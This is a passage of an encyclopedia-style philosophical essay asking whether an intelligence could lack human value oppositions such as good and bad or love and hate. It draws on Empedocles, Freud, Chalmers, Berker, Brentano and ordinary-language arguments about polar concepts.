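# Whether an intelligence without human oppositions of value is conceivable

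## The question, and what it takes to conceive of such a mind

An opposition of value is a pair such as good and bad, love and hate, or creation and destruction, in which one side counts in a thing's favor and the other counts against it. Humans sort much of the world this way, often without thinking. Whether an intelligence could understand the world yet lack some or all of these oppositions is a question in the philosophy of mind, with roots in ethics, psychology and the history of religion. The description of such a mind may prove incoherent once someone tries to fill in the details.

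Two of the pairs have a long written history. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empedocles* recounts, the philosopher Empedocles explained the physical world in the middle of the fifth century BCE by four "roots" (earth, air, fire and water) and two active principles, Love and Strife. Love combines the elements into mixtures and Strife separates them; *Empedocles of Acragas* describes the two as "quasi-psychological powers". According to an older version of the Stanford entry, Empedocles thought both were eternal and equally balanced, though the influence of each rises and falls. A final victory for Love would not be good, because everything would then mix into a single lump and change and growth would stop, as Buckingham points out in *Empedocles on Love and Strife*.

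Sigmund Freud placed a similar pair inside living things. In *Civilization and Its Discontents* he set Eros, an instinct that binds living substance into ever larger units, against a death instinct that works to dissolve those units and return them to an inorganic state. He proposed to explain the phenomena of life by the interplay of the two. He admitted that signs of Eros were conspicuous while the death instinct was hard to demonstrate, and he thought it more fruitful to suppose that part of the death instinct turns outward and appears as aggression. Later, in *Analysis Terminable and Interminable* (1937), he declared Empedocles's two principles "both in name and function, the same" as his Eros and destructiveness, in a passage that *Language and Psychoanalysis* quotes.

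If Freud was right, no living creature has one drive without the other. That would be a fact about biology, just as Empedocles's balance would be a fact about physics. Neither account gives a reason to think that the idea of a mind requires the pair.

### Six readings

"A mind without oppositions of value" can mean at least six things, and it is easy to argue for one while picturing another.

1. A mind has one side of an opposition without the other. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who does not feel physical pain, also has little or no experience of suffering, fear, anxiety or sadness, and yet has plenty of good experiences, as the philosopher David Chalmers reports in *Sentience and Moral Status*.
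2. A mind ranks outcomes from better to worse without calling any of them good or bad. A traveller puts the train above the bus and the bus above walking, and has no opinion on whether any of the three is a good way to travel.
3. A mind feels neither pleasure nor pain. Chalmers's "philosophical Vulcans" are conscious beings who perceive, think and act without any such feelings.
4. A mind wants nothing at all. The nearest example is an extreme kind of "pure thinker", an imagined being that has conscious thoughts, about mathematics say, but no senses, no feelings and no motive to do anything.
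5. A mind draws the distinctions and is not held by them. A monk knows which of two bowls holds the better food, would tell anyone who asked, and takes whichever is nearer.
6. A mind lives by oppositions other than the human ones. A creature might seek out symmetrical things, flee lopsided ones, and find nothing to choose between kindness and cruelty.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not commit us to answering yes to the next. Cameron's life suggests that a person can enjoy a good deal while hardly suffering, but it gives no reason to think that a person could lack enjoyment too. A philosophical Vulcan feels nothing pleasant or unpleasant but still has goals, such as advancing science or helping those around it, so someone can accept that Vulcans are conceivable and still deny that a mind could want nothing. The traveller with the ranking may be as miserable on the bus as anybody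 else. The creature that flees lopsided things has an opposition of value as stark as any human one, so it could show at most that minds need not share the particular pairs that people have.

### Consciousness, affect, desire and moral status

Consciousness here means having experiences from the inside. If a bat is conscious, then being a bat feels some way to the bat. Chalmers distinguishes several varieties, including the experience of seeing and hearing, of pleasure and pain, and of thinking and acting. A pocket calculator presumably has none of these, so nobody is puzzled that it feels neither pleasure nor pain. The absence of pleasure and pain is interesting only in a being that is conscious in other ways.

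Affect means feelings with a positive or negative character, such as pleasure, pain, joy and fear. Philosophers call that character valence. The word "sentience" is less useful because, as Chalmers notes, writers use it to mean consciousness in general, affect alone, or mere sensory responsiveness.

A desire is a state that moves its owner to bring something about. In Chalmers's account of its usual profile, a being with a desire has a goal, believes the goal is worth pursuing, and is motivated to do what it thinks will achieve it. Feeling is not part of that profile. Other philosophers, including Galen Strawson and Declan Smithies, defend theories on which a desire requires some pleasure or satisfaction at getting the thing desired, or perhaps at the prospect of getting it. If they are right, a being without affect, including pleasure and pain, has no desires either. The wider definition,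 on which a desire may or may not come with a feeling, has the advantage of leaving that question open.

A being has moral status if it matters in moral decisions for its own sake. On the standard view, humans and dogs have moral status and cups do not. Whether a mind is conceivable is a separate question from whether it would matter morally, but many of the strange minds in this literature come from arguments about moral status. Chalmers uses his Vulcans to argue that a being with no affect would matter about as much as a human does. The argument works only if Vulcans are conceivable, which some of his opponents deny.

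### Seeming conceivable and being conceivable

Chalmers distinguishes several senses of "conceivable" in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*. A statement is prima facie (at first sight) conceivable for a person who has thought about it and cannot rule it out by reasoning alone. It is ideally conceivable if no amount of better reasoning would rule it out. "There is a flying pig" is conceivable in the first sense and almost certainly in the second.

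A claim can be conceivable at first sight and still be impossible. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is the claim that every even number greater than two is the sum of two prime numbers. Someone who knows no proof either way can rule out neither the conjecture nor its denial, so both are conceivable at first sight. But one of them is false, and a false statement of arithmetic could not have been true.

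These tests are negative, in that a statement passes if reasoning reveals no contradiction in it. Positive conceivability requires more, namely that one can coherently imagine a situation in which the statement is true. One need not form a mental picture of the situation, since people can imagine molecules, or an invisible being that leaves no trace. But one must be able to keep adding details to it without revealing a contradiction.

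The philosopher Stephen Yablo built a rule on this idea in 1993. As *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* summarizes it, a person is justified in judging something possible if they can imagine a world that they take to verify it. To verify a claim in this sense, the imagined world must make it true, not just provide evidence for it. Someone who imagines mathematicians announcing a proof of Goldbach's conjecture has imagined good evidence for the conjecture, but has not imagined the conjecture being true. It is easy to make the same mistake about unusual minds. Imagining a calm face and an even voice is not enough to imagine a person without strong likes and dislikes, because a person with violent likes and dislikes and excellent self-control would look and sound the same.

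The Grim Reaper paradox shows how a description can seem coherent until someone spells it out. A man is alive at noon, and an endless series of reapers is waiting for him. Reaper 1 will kill him at 1:00 if he is still alive, reaper 2 at 12:30 on the same condition, reaper 3 at 12:15, and so on, with the time after noon halving for each reaper. Every killing is instantaneous, only a reaper can kill him, and he stays dead once killed. Any one of these reapers is easy to imagine, and a long line of them hardly seems harder.

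The man cannot be alive at any moment after noon, because some reaper's appointment always falls between noon and that moment. But no reaper can have killed him. If reaper 50 did, he was alive when it arrived, so he had survived reaper 51, who came earlier and had orders to kill him. The same reasoning rules out every other reaper. The man must therefore be dead, though nothing can have killed him. The contradiction comes from combining the parts of the story. Descriptions of unusual minds also combine parts. For example, "it thinks, it acts, and nothing is better or worse to it" has three parts that are each imaginable alone.

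The philosopher Peter van Inwagen doubts that people can pass the positive test for far-fetched scenarios, because nobody can describe such scenarios in the relevant detail. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* defends a version of Yablo's rule against him, and warns that his argument also applies to everyday judgements about what is possible, which few people want to give up. His doubt still has some force here, because a mind without any opposition of value is about as far-fetched as scenarios get, and a one-line description of it is weak evidence. A description is more trustworthy if it also explains obvious further points, such as what the mind attends to and why it finishes one thought before starting another.

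### From conceivable to possible to buildable

Even something ideally conceivable may not be possible. A person can coherently imagine finding out that the clear liquid in rivers and seas is not H2O, but many philosophers hold that since water is H2O, it could not have been anything else. Philosophers still dispute whether some carefully chosen kind of conceivability guarantees possibility.

The laws of nature further narrow what is possible. An object moving at a billion metres per second involves no contradiction, and perhaps one could exist in a world with other laws. In this world nothing can move that fast, because it is more than three times the speed of light. Many things that the laws permit are still beyond what any engineer could make or evolution could produce. For example, it might be that a conscious mind without pleasure or pain is conceivable but that no nervous system could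 work that way.

The idea of such a mind could be coherent even if nobody could build one, and showing that it is coherent would not explain how to start building one. Actual cases are different because whatever exists is possible, so a single well-described human being can be better evidence than a lot of careful imagining.

### How a definition of intelligence can decide the matter

A much quicker way to reach a verdict is to define "intelligence" so that the answer follows. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to any machine. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they started from ten definitions of human intelligence and looked for common features. All ten concern an individual dealing with an environment. The definitions tie intelligence to success or profit, which implies a goal, and stress learning and adapting, which implies that the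 environment can surprise the individual. From these features they derived the formula that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

That definition excludes a mind that wants nothing. One might object that an ability can go unused, as a sleeping swimmer can still swim. Legg and Hutter grant that an agent could perhaps be intelligent "in an abstract sense" with no objective to apply its intelligence to, but they set the case aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. That is a sensible reason for someone designing a test, but it has no bearing on whether the idea is coherent.

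Legg and Hutter let the agent learn its goal from rewards, much as a trainer guides an animal with food. In their definition, a reward is a signal that the agent doesn't have to feel, so a philosophical Vulcan could score very well.

Other definitions leave goals out. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy definitions. Nine of the 18 from researchers in artificial intelligence use the word "goal" or "goals", but none of the 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts does. One dictionary defines intelligence as "the capacity to learn, reason, and understand". Among psychologists, Cyril Burt described a quality that is "intellectual and not emotional or moral", and Lewis Terman described the ability "to carry on abstract thinking". A being that only followed proofs would satisfy Terman's wording without wanting anything. A statement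 signed by 52 experts falls somewhere between definitions that mention goals and those that don't, since it lists planning and solving problems alongside reasoning and the comprehension of complex ideas.

Legg and Hutter object that Terman's version relies on "abstract thinking", which is as hard to define as intelligence. That is fair, but "goal" is not a simple notion either, and *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) examines their definition to expose its "problematic nature". They also reply that reasoning, planning and abstract thought help an agent achieve its goals, so their own definition already covers these abilities. This is true of agents that have goals, but it does not show that anything able to reason must have a goal.

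It may be a mistake to ask which definition of intelligence is correct. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that an exact concept that replaces a vague everyday one can be more or less satisfactory, but never strictly right or wrong. Carnap judged such replacements by their similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. For example, defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact but would fail on similarity.

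To compare humans with machines, Chen reviews six rival definitions of intelligence and settles on the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. A mind with no values of any kind could have the first ability. The second involves value, since it is hard to see how anything could benefit a being for which no outcome was better than another.

Finding out which minds are coherent is a different purpose from Chen's or Legg and Hutter's, and a definition of intelligence that excludes half the candidates by its wording does not suit it. A definition based on reasoning and understanding works better. It leaves open whether an intelligence can lack values, because it may still turn out that nothing can reason without at least wanting to get the answer right.

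## What makes two values opposites

How a mind could lack the pair "good and bad" depends on what kind of opposites they are. If bad is only the absence of good, as darkness is the absence of light, then a mind that recognizes good has little left to learn about bad. But if bad is something in its own right, a mind could know a great deal about good and still not understand bad.

### Three kinds of opposites

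The philosopher Selim Berker, in *Is There Anti-Fittingness?*, distinguishes three kinds of opposites, working partly from what linguists have found out about opposite words.

Two opposites are privative if at least one of them is just the lack of the other, as sobriety is the lack of drunkenness. Sometimes each is the lack of the other, as with the permitted and the forbidden. Two opposites are polar if each is something in its own right and is the reverse of the other. Berker's model is positive and negative electric charge. A negative charge is more than the lack of a positive one, and some things have neither. He admits that "reverse" is a metaphor, but thinks there may be no better way to explain such a basic notion. Conversive opposites are the two ends of a single relation, such as lender and borrower or parent and child. Berker finds these puzzling because most relations have two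 ends, but people see only some of these pairs as opposites, and don't count seeing and being seen among them.

Berker relies mainly on what he calls the Neither-Nor Test to tell privative opposites from polar ones. Two properties already known to be opposites are polar if something of the relevant sort can have neither, and privative if it can't. Happy and unhappy are polar because a person can be neither, while married and unmarried are privative because everyone is one or the other. The number 7 is neither drunk nor sober, but this doesn't show that drunk and sober are polar, because a number isn't the sort of thing that can drink. Borderline cases don't count either. We may hesitate over whether a plate with a faint smear is clean or dirty, but the plate is one or the other once we fix exactly what "clean" means.

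The test works only on pairs that are already opposites, and two things can exclude each other without being opposites. No number is both prime and divisible by 12, yet being prime is not the opposite of being divisible by 12. Likewise, nothing is both good and neutral in value, but neutral is not the opposite of good. Exclusion is therefore at most a consequence of polar opposition, and finding that a mind can't hold two attitudes at once is not enough to show that they are opposites in value.

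Berker has another test for opposites that come in degrees. If one person is drunker than another, she is also less sober, because there is only one thing to measure. With polar opposites such as beauty and ugliness, there are two things to measure, so one painting can be more beautiful than another without being less ugly, say because it has a lovelier sky and an equally hideous foreground.

### Good and bad

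Berker treats good and bad as a standard case of polar opposites. To illustrate neutral outcomes, he borrows two examples from other philosophers: an astronaut who would like to leave some parsley on the moon, and an amateur mathematician who would like the number of atoms in the universe to be prime. If neither outcome has any value or disvalue, indifference is the fitting attitude to both. He also points out that we reach an overall verdict on an outcome by weighing the respects in which it is good against those in which it is bad. We judge purity differently. A contaminated sample is impure because of what contaminates it, and the purity of the rest doesn't offset that.

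An old and influential tradition holds that evil is only a lack. Augustine, writing in the early fifth century, compared evil to disease and wounds. When a body heals, he observed in his *Enchiridion*, the wound does not leave the body and go to live somewhere else. It ceases to exist, because it was never a thing, only a defect in a thing. Thomas Aquinas refined the idea in the thirteenth century. In the *Summa Theologiae* he denied that every absence of good is an evil, since otherwise a man would be in a bad way for lacking the strength of a lion. Blindness is bad in a man because sight belongs to human nature. An evil, on this account, is the absence of a good that the thing ought to have. (Berker's word "privative" is broader, and covers any lack at all, whether or not the missing thing ought to be there.)

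The Neither-Nor Test shows where Aquinas and Berker disagree, but it can't persuade a convinced follower of Aquinas that Berker is right. Aquinas also held that whatever exists is good to the extent that it exists, so he would not accept that anything is truly neutral, and anyone who judges the parsley neutral has already rejected his view.

Pain is a harder case for the tradition. A numb hand and a burnt hand both lack pleasant sensations, but the burnt hand also hurts, and the hurt seems to be something extra. A defender can reply that the evil in a burn is the damaged tissue, and that the pain is a healthy nerve working properly. This reply is reasonable for burns but much less convincing for chronic pain that signals no damage, where what is obviously bad is how the pain feels. At least for feelings, then, Berker's view seems better.

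Augustine's comparison of good and evil to health and sickness can also support the opposite conclusion. Berker agrees that health and sickness are privative opposites, but says that whether a person is healthy overall depends only on the ways in which they are sick. That suggests that health is the absence of sickness, not the reverse. If good and evil were like health and sickness, someone could just as well conclude that good is only the absence of evil.

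The two views have different consequences for a mind that lacks the pair. If good and bad are polar, such a mind is missing two things, and whether it could miss only one is a separate question. A mind that recognized good but not bad would see good and neutral things and overlook the bad ones. If bad is a lack, the same mind would overlook nothing that exists. It could work out what everyone else means by "bad" once it understood that a thing can be absent and that some goods are due. It could stay ignorant of bad only by lacking one of those ideas. For example, a mind with no notion of what is due to a creature might notice that a blind horse and a stone both lack sight, but see no difference between the two cases.

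### Love and hate

Most people would name hate as the opposite of love, but indifference could also be considered its opposite. In *Instincts and Their Vicissitudes* (1915), Sigmund Freud listed three opposites of love: hating, being loved, and indifference, which is the opposite of loving and hating taken together (quoted in Fong, 2022, *To Love and Be Loved*).

Freud linked each of the three opposites of loving to a contrast that he thought governs mental life. He linked indifference to the contrast between self and world, because the infant at first loves only itself and has no interest in anything outside. He linked hate to the contrast between pleasure and displeasure, because the infant comes to associate the outside world with displeasure and is then repelled by what it used to ignore. Freud concluded that indifference begins as the forerunner of hate and dislike and then becomes "a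 special case" of them. He linked being loved to the contrast between activity and passivity, but dismissed it in a single sentence. Fong thinks this was a missed opportunity, because people can love and be loved without any conflict, and might even regard that as the ideal. In Berker's terms, loving and being loved would be conversive opposites, and they have little in common with good and bad, since nobody minds having both at once.

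Freud (1915) argued that love and hate have separate origins rather than a common one. He thought that hate is older and grows out of the self's struggle to preserve itself, while love begins with the pleasure an infant gets from its own body. In his account, the two become opposites only later, when the sexual instincts have matured. One can doubt this history of infancy and still find the general idea useful. Two feelings would fit the description of polar opposites if they had separate sources and neither was the absence of the other.

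Love and hate also seem to pass the Neither-Nor Test, since most of us neither love nor hate the stranger in the next seat. If they are opposites at all, they are polar opposites, with indifference in the middle. But Berker doubts that they are polar opposites. A jilted lover who fears being unlovable is afraid that he isn't fit to be loved, rather than that he is fit to be hated. So "unlovable" expresses a mere lack, whereas "undesirable" describes something we would want to avoid. Berker suggests that the words differ in this way because desire has a polar opposite, aversion, and love has none.

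He acknowledges that others will resist this conclusion, and that he has not fully defended the hypothesis behind it. One reason to resist it is that English has another word, "hateful", for what is fit to be hated. Perhaps "hateful" is the true opposite of "lovable", and "unlovable" means only "not lovable", just as "bad" is the opposite of "good" and "not good" means only the absence of good. In that case we can learn nothing about love and hate from the jilted lover's choice of word.

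Calling love a positive emotion and hate a negative one runs several contrasts together, as Robert Solomon and Lori Stone argue in *On "Positive" and "Negative" Emotions* (2002). A positive emotion may be one that feels pleasant, one that draws a person toward its object, one that involves a high opinion of the object, or one that it is virtuous to have. An emotion can be positive in some of these senses and negative in others. Anger at a bully, for example, may feel bad and involve a low opinion of him, yet draw the angry person toward him and be virtuous. Unrequited love is often more miserable than a satisfying hatred. In *The Phenomena of Love and Hate* (1978), Hamlyn also sees love and hate as important counterexamples to some common philosophical theories of the emotions.

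"A mind beyond love and hate" could describe very different minds. One is indifferent to everything. Another is fond of many things and hates nothing. A third has strong likes and dislikes but lacks the attachment to particular individuals that separates loving a person from liking ice cream. Showing that one of these minds is conceivable does not show that the others are.

### Creation and destruction

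Linguists often have a special category for pairs in which one change undoes another, such as tying and untying or damaging and repairing. Berker sees no need for it, because he considers these polar opposites that happen to involve a process. Creation and destruction look like another such pair. To create something is to bring it from absence to presence, and to destroy it is to do the reverse. Absence is presumably the lack of presence, so the two end points are privative opposites. The changes themselves are polar opposites, because many changes to a thing, such as moving a chair across a room, neither create it nor destroy it.

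Unlike good and bad, creation and destruction are always the creation or destruction of something. Many lodgepole pines in western North America carry cones that resin has sealed shut, sometimes for years. The heat of a fire that kills a stand of these pines also melts the resin, and the cones open and drop their seeds on ground that the fire has cleared of shade.

A logger who counts mature trees will call the fire destruction. A botanist who counts living pines ten years later may find more than there were before. An ecologist who studies the forest as a whole may say that nothing began or ended, since this kind of forest persists by burning and regrowing. A chemist who follows the carbon atoms will find that none were created or destroyed, though many left in the smoke. These people need not disagree about any event in the fire. They describe it differently because they track different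 things, and a mind that tracked still other things would describe it differently again.

The opposition between creation and destruction is still real. Once we pick a particular tree or seedling, there is a fact about whether the fire ended it or helped it begin. The fire can also be both creative and destructive without contradiction, because it destroyed one thing and made way for another. But whether the fire as a whole was creative or destructive depends on what we choose to count.

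Even after that choice, the fire is not yet good or bad. The eradication of smallpox destroyed something, and almost everybody is glad of it. Creation and destruction are opposites in value only if it also matters whether the thing exists. A mind could therefore accurately record what begins and what ends without favoring either. To lack even the distinction between creation and destruction, it would have to stop picking out things that last for a while and then cease to exist, which is a much larger change than giving up a preference for trees.

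### Brentano on love, hate and the good

The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano used "love and hate" far more broadly than most people do. According to Kriegel's *Brentano's Classification of Mental Phenomena*, he sorted mental states by how they present their objects. A mere presentation is neutral, as when we contemplate something without taking a view of it. A judgment presents its object as true or false. The third class presents its object as good or bad. Brentano never found a satisfactory name for this class, and often called it the phenomena of love and hate.

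Brentano's class of love and hate includes emotions, acts of will, and pleasure and pain. Someone who wants a beer, wishes for one, or enjoys one is presenting beer as good, so all three are cases of love in his sense. A person who wishes to be immortal also presents immortality as good, even if the wish is hopeless and they have no inclination to act on it. In this broad sense, love and hate are close to liking and disliking, which Berker accepts as polar. His doubts concern love and hate in the narrower, everyday sense.

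Judging and loving each have a positive and a negative form, while presentations have neither. Unlike truth, goodness allows comparison, so Brentano added preference, which ranks one thing as better than another, as a third form alongside love and hate. His scheme also allows contemplation or judgment without any love or hate, though whether a whole mind could function with only those is a separate question.

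The states in this third class can be correct or incorrect, much as judgments can. Brentano used this to explain what good is. Something is good if it is "worthy of love" (quoted in Alfano, 2009, *A Danger of Definition*), meaning that loving it would be correct. Insight is worthy of love and therefore good, and error is worthy of hate and therefore bad.

Textor (2017), in *Brentano's Empiricism and the Philosophy of Intentionality*, argues that Brentano did not intend this as a definition that breaks "good" down into simpler ideas. Brentano thought that some concepts can only be explained by pointing to examples. It would be useless to explain "red" to someone we could never show anything red. In Textor's account, Brentano thought the concepts of truth and goodness come from experience in the same way, with the concept of truth coming from our inner awareness of our own judgments.

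If goodness has a parallel source in our awareness of our own loves, a mind that had never loved or hated anything, even in the broad sense, could not fully grasp what "good" means. It might learn to apply the word reliably, as a colorblind person can learn which traffic light is red from its position. This claim about which minds are possible is only as strong as the theory of concepts behind it. Someone who thinks a mind can acquire concepts by reasoning, or have them innately, need not accept it.

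Brentano also looked for laws connecting the good, the bad, and what exists. The German philosopher Max Scheler built on them in *Formalism in Ethics*, published between 1913 and 1916, and stated four:

- The existence of something good is itself good.
- The non-existence of something good is bad.
- The existence of something bad is itself bad.
- The non-existence of something bad is good.

Existence and value combine like positive and negative numbers in multiplication. The existence of something good is good, and so is the non-existence of something bad. The existence of something bad is bad, and so is the non-existence of something good.

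These laws don't allow the absence of something good or bad to be neutral. Nobody is playing a string quartet in the middle of the Sahara right now. A performance there might well be good, so by the second law its absence is bad. By the same reasoning, the desert is bad in countless other ways, because countless other good things could be happening there and aren't. By the fourth law it is also good in countless ways, since nobody is being tortured there, for example. It seems more sensible to say that most of these absences are neutral.

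There are two ways to weaken Scheler's second law. We could follow Aquinas and apply it only to goods that are due, so that silence is bad in a concert hall where the audience has paid, and neutral in the desert. Or we could adopt Brentano's more cautious principle that it is correct to prefer the existence of a good thing to its non-existence, which doesn't make the absence bad. Under Scheler's law, a mind that correctly found anything good would have to find its absence bad, so it could never have one side of the opposition without the other. Under Brentano's principle, it would only have to prefer having the good thing to not having it.

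### Approving and disapproving of the same thing

Defining good by what people approve of and bad by what they disapprove of leads to a logical problem. Alfano sets it out for a theory that he takes from the philosopher Jesse Prinz. Four claims are enough:

1. A thing is good if and only if someone is disposed to approve of it after careful reflection.
2. A thing is bad if and only if someone is disposed to disapprove of it after careful reflection.
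3. Nothing is both good and bad.
4. Someone is disposed, after careful reflection, both to approve and to disapprove of the same thing.

The first, second and fourth claims imply that something is both good and bad, which contradicts the third. More generally, if we define good as A and bad as D, then "nothing is both good and bad" is true only if nothing is both A and D, and the definitions don't guarantee that.

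The problem goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates considers the suggestion that the pious is whatever the gods love. He replies that the gods quarrel, so the same thing would be both pious and impious. Alfano avoids relying on quarrels by imagining a world with only one person in it, and his case depends on that person's mixed feelings. His motto is the Roman poet Catullus's line "Odi et amo" ("I hate and I love").

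Mixed feelings can also be fitting, which is a problem for a theory like Brentano's that concerns what people ought to love rather than what they do love. Alfano's example is Ximene, from the popular stories of El Cid. She loves El Cid passionately, but he kills her father in a duel of honor. Her dying father asks her to take revenge, and she promises she will. It would be strange to tell her that only one of her feelings is appropriate. If both are, such a theory implies that El Cid is both good and bad.

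The obvious objection is that her feelings aren't really mixed. She may love the man and hate what he did, or one feeling may be moral and the other not. Or, as Freud once said of ambivalence, she may be like two people merged into one. Alfano accepts that each of these explains some cases, but he needs only one case that none of them explains, and he doubts that Catullus loves Lesbia and merely hates her behavior.

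He also rejects some simple fixes. Defining "bad" as "not good" would make everything neutral bad. Defining it as "draws disapproval and is not good" would give good priority over bad for no reason, since we could equally do the reverse.

Lutz (2010), in *Concept Formation in Ethical Theories*, strengthens the objection and then offers a way out. If nobody ever happened to have mixed feelings, the definitions would produce no actual contradiction. But "nothing is both good and bad" is supposed to be true because of what the words mean. If the definitions are also true by meaning, it follows from meaning alone that nobody both approves and disapproves of the same thing. That is plainly not a matter of meaning, so the objection holds as long as mixed feelings are conceivable, even if nobody has them.

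His main repair is to call a thing good if it draws approval and no disapproval, and bad if it draws disapproval and no approval. Neither definition mentions the other word, so neither good nor bad comes first. He also offers a weaker set of conditions that gives no verdict on mixed cases. The proposals differ only when both attitudes are present:

| Attitudes toward the thing | Original definitions | Lutz's new definitions | Lutz's weaker conditions |
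|---|---|---|---|
| Approval only | Good | Good | Good |
| Disapproval only | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Both | Good and bad | Neither | No verdict |
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |

The new definitions are consistent, but they have serious drawbacks. In Prinz's theory, as Lutz acknowledges, a thing stops being good as soon as anyone is disposed to disapprove of it. The definitions also fail to distinguish conflicting feelings from the absence of feeling. Ximene is torn about El Cid and has no feelings about a pebble, yet both come out as neither good nor bad. A mind that loved and hated everything in equal measure would, by these definitions, find nothing good and nothing bad, though it would be far from serene.

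A more natural solution is to say that El Cid is good in one respect and bad in another. Alfano thinks that bringing in reasons in this way may help, more easily for fitting-attitude theories than for Prinz's, but he leaves open whether it can succeed. The solution is also consistent with Berker's observation that an overall verdict on good and bad has to take both into account. On this view, being good in some respect doesn't exclude being bad in some respect, and only the overall verdicts exclude each other. Anyone who accepts this solution still has to explain how the respects combine into a verdict, and whether a mind that noticed all of them would have to reach one.

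## Whether one opposite needs the other

Many people believe that there could be no good without bad. The Daoist claim that beauty and ugliness arise together expresses a similar thought, and so does the everyday remark that nobody values health until they fall ill. If the belief is right, no mind could have one side of an opposition of value and lack the other. But "there is no good without bad" can express at least four different claims:

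1. Existence: if nothing were bad, nothing could be good.
2. Meaning: the idea of good would have no content unless it contrasted with the idea of bad.
3. Learning: nobody could acquire the idea of good without having met something bad.
4. Noticing: good things could exist in a world without bad ones, but nobody there would notice or appreciate them.

In *The Polarity Fallacy*, the philosopher Marcus Singer imagines a world where it is always light everywhere. The inhabitants might never notice the light, since they have no darkness to compare it with, but it would still be light. So for some pairs, people may need one opposite to notice the other, even though the other can exist without it.

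Singer's "polarity fallacy" is the inference that two opposites must both exist because nobody can understand the idea of one without the idea of the other. He quotes a 1928 book whose author held that the idea of freedom would have no meaning if slavery did not exist. Singer replies that at most we need the idea of slavery, which we could have in a world with no slaves. Children learn what the bogeyman is even though he doesn't exist. Singer thinks good and evil depend on each other for their meaning, and perhaps for how we come to know them, but not for their existence. He says the same of love and hate, and finds it "surely conceivable" that everyone should love someone and nobody hate anyone.

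This refutes the inference that evil must exist because we have an idea of good. It is less useful for deciding which minds are possible. If Singer is right about meaning, a mind in a perfectly pleasant world still could not understand "good" unless it also understood "bad". A mind there that understood "good" would therefore have both concepts, but no occasion to apply "bad".

### Vague words and counterfeit coins

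The argument that meaning needs contrast was most popular in the mid-twentieth century, when many English-speaking philosophers hoped to dissolve old puzzles by studying how people ordinarily use words. Norman Malcolm gave a clear version in 1942, which *Polar Concepts and Metaphysical Arguments* (Grant, 1956) quotes at length and then attacks.

Malcolm said that certain words work in pairs, such as "large" and "small" or "vague" and "clear". Suppose a philosopher persuades everyone that all words are really vague, so that nobody calls a word clear any more. "Vague" would then lose the contrast that was essential to its meaning, and people would drop it as useless. But they would still want to distinguish words like "bald" from words like "seventeen", so they would have to invent a new pair of words for the old distinction, and the reform would have achieved nothing.

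By the same reasoning, a being that called everything good would convey nothing by the word. This is plausible, but the argument is usually meant to support the stronger claim that "good" needs "bad" in particular.

In *Dilemmas*, Gilbert Ryle (1954) used a related argument against philosophers who infer that our senses might always mislead us because they sometimes do. He pointed out that counterfeiters have nothing to counterfeit in a country without coins. They could hand out decorated brass discs, but the discs would not be false coins. In a country that does have coins, a citizen may suspect any coin in his pocket, but he can't suppose that all coins are counterfeit, because there would be no answer to the question "Counterfeits of what?"

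The example of counterfeit coins is persuasive, but it gives little support to the idea that good needs bad. Counterfeits can't exist without genuine coins, but a country could use genuine coins for centuries without a single forgery. If bad depends on good in the same way, then nothing could be bad unless something were good, but many things could be good without anything being bad. Augustine and Aquinas, who thought of evil as a defect in something good, would have accepted that.

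Ryle also remarked that "Ice could not be thin if ice could not be thick." This does apply in both directions, but it requires only that thick ice be possible. Every pond in the world could still be thinly frozen. Similarly, "good" may require only that something bad be possible.

*A Polar Concept Argument for the Existence of Abstracta* (Franceschi, 2004) quotes a stronger version of the argument from Anthony Grayling's summary of Ryle. According to this summary, we can't grasp either side of such a pair without grasping the other, and to understand an idea is to be able to apply it. So, since we understand what an error is, we must sometimes get things right. The weak step is the one from understanding to applying. Grayling mentions the objection that, by the same reasoning, something immortal and something perfect would have to exist because we understand "mortal" and "imperfect".

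Franceschi thinks a related argument can be saved, and uses it to defend the existence of abstract objects such as numbers. His version starts from the premise that the universe is "well-balanced", meaning that if one side of a pair has instances, so does the other, as with hot and cold or positive and negative charge. Even if true, this would not help here, because he restricts the argument to pairs that carry no praise or blame, which excludes words such as beautiful and ugly.

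Sally Parker Ryan (2010) defends Malcolm in *Reconsidering Ordinary Language Philosophy*. Critics took him to mean that whatever people ordinarily say must be true, which would be absurd. Ryan reads him as describing which statements a community treats as necessary. We treat "a vixen is a fox" as necessary because we refuse to count anything else as a vixen. If someone claimed to have found a vixen that was not a fox, we would wonder whether they knew the word. Such practices can change, and Malcolm thought that even the laws of logic might one day be different.

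This makes his position easier to defend but less useful for ruling out a kind of mind. If "good" requires "bad" because of how people use the two words, the requirement holds only for people, and only as long as they use the words that way, whereas another intelligence might have other practices.

### Grant's world without convex surfaces

Grant called this argument "the polar principle" and thought it failed even for human language. By "polar" terms he meant mainly the opposites that puzzle philosophers, such as dreaming and waking or mental and material, as opposed to straightforward pairs like husband and wife. Berker instead uses "polar" for opposites that are each something in their own right.

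He first disputes Malcolm's account of what the philosopher is trying to do. Malcolm assumed that someone who says "all words are vague" wants to change how we speak, and then showed that the change would be pointless. No philosopher who said it would accept that description. The remark is more likely meant to draw attention to a likeness between words we call clear and words we call vague. Whether the likeness is real doesn't depend on whether changing our vocabulary would be convenient.

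Malcolm also overlooked that the contrast between clear and vague would survive in other uses. Even if we stopped calling any word clear, we could still say that the water in one brook is clearer than in another, or that we saw the vague outline of a figure. People would understand "all words are vague" because they knew the contrast from those uses.

Grant then tests the theory of meaning behind the principle on an ordinary pair of opposites, "concave" and "convex". The example is a world in which every surface is either flat or concave, and the inhabitants have never thought of one that bulges outward. They could obviously still have a word for concave surfaces, which they would use to distinguish bowls and hollows from tabletops. If "concave" got its meaning from the contrast with "convex", they could have no such word.

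Grant allows that a word needs to contrast with something, but it needn't be one particular word. In our language, a surface that isn't concave may be either flat or convex. In theirs, every surface is called either "flat" or "concave". If all the flat surfaces also happened to be white and all the concave ones some other color, "white" could serve as the contrast to "concave".

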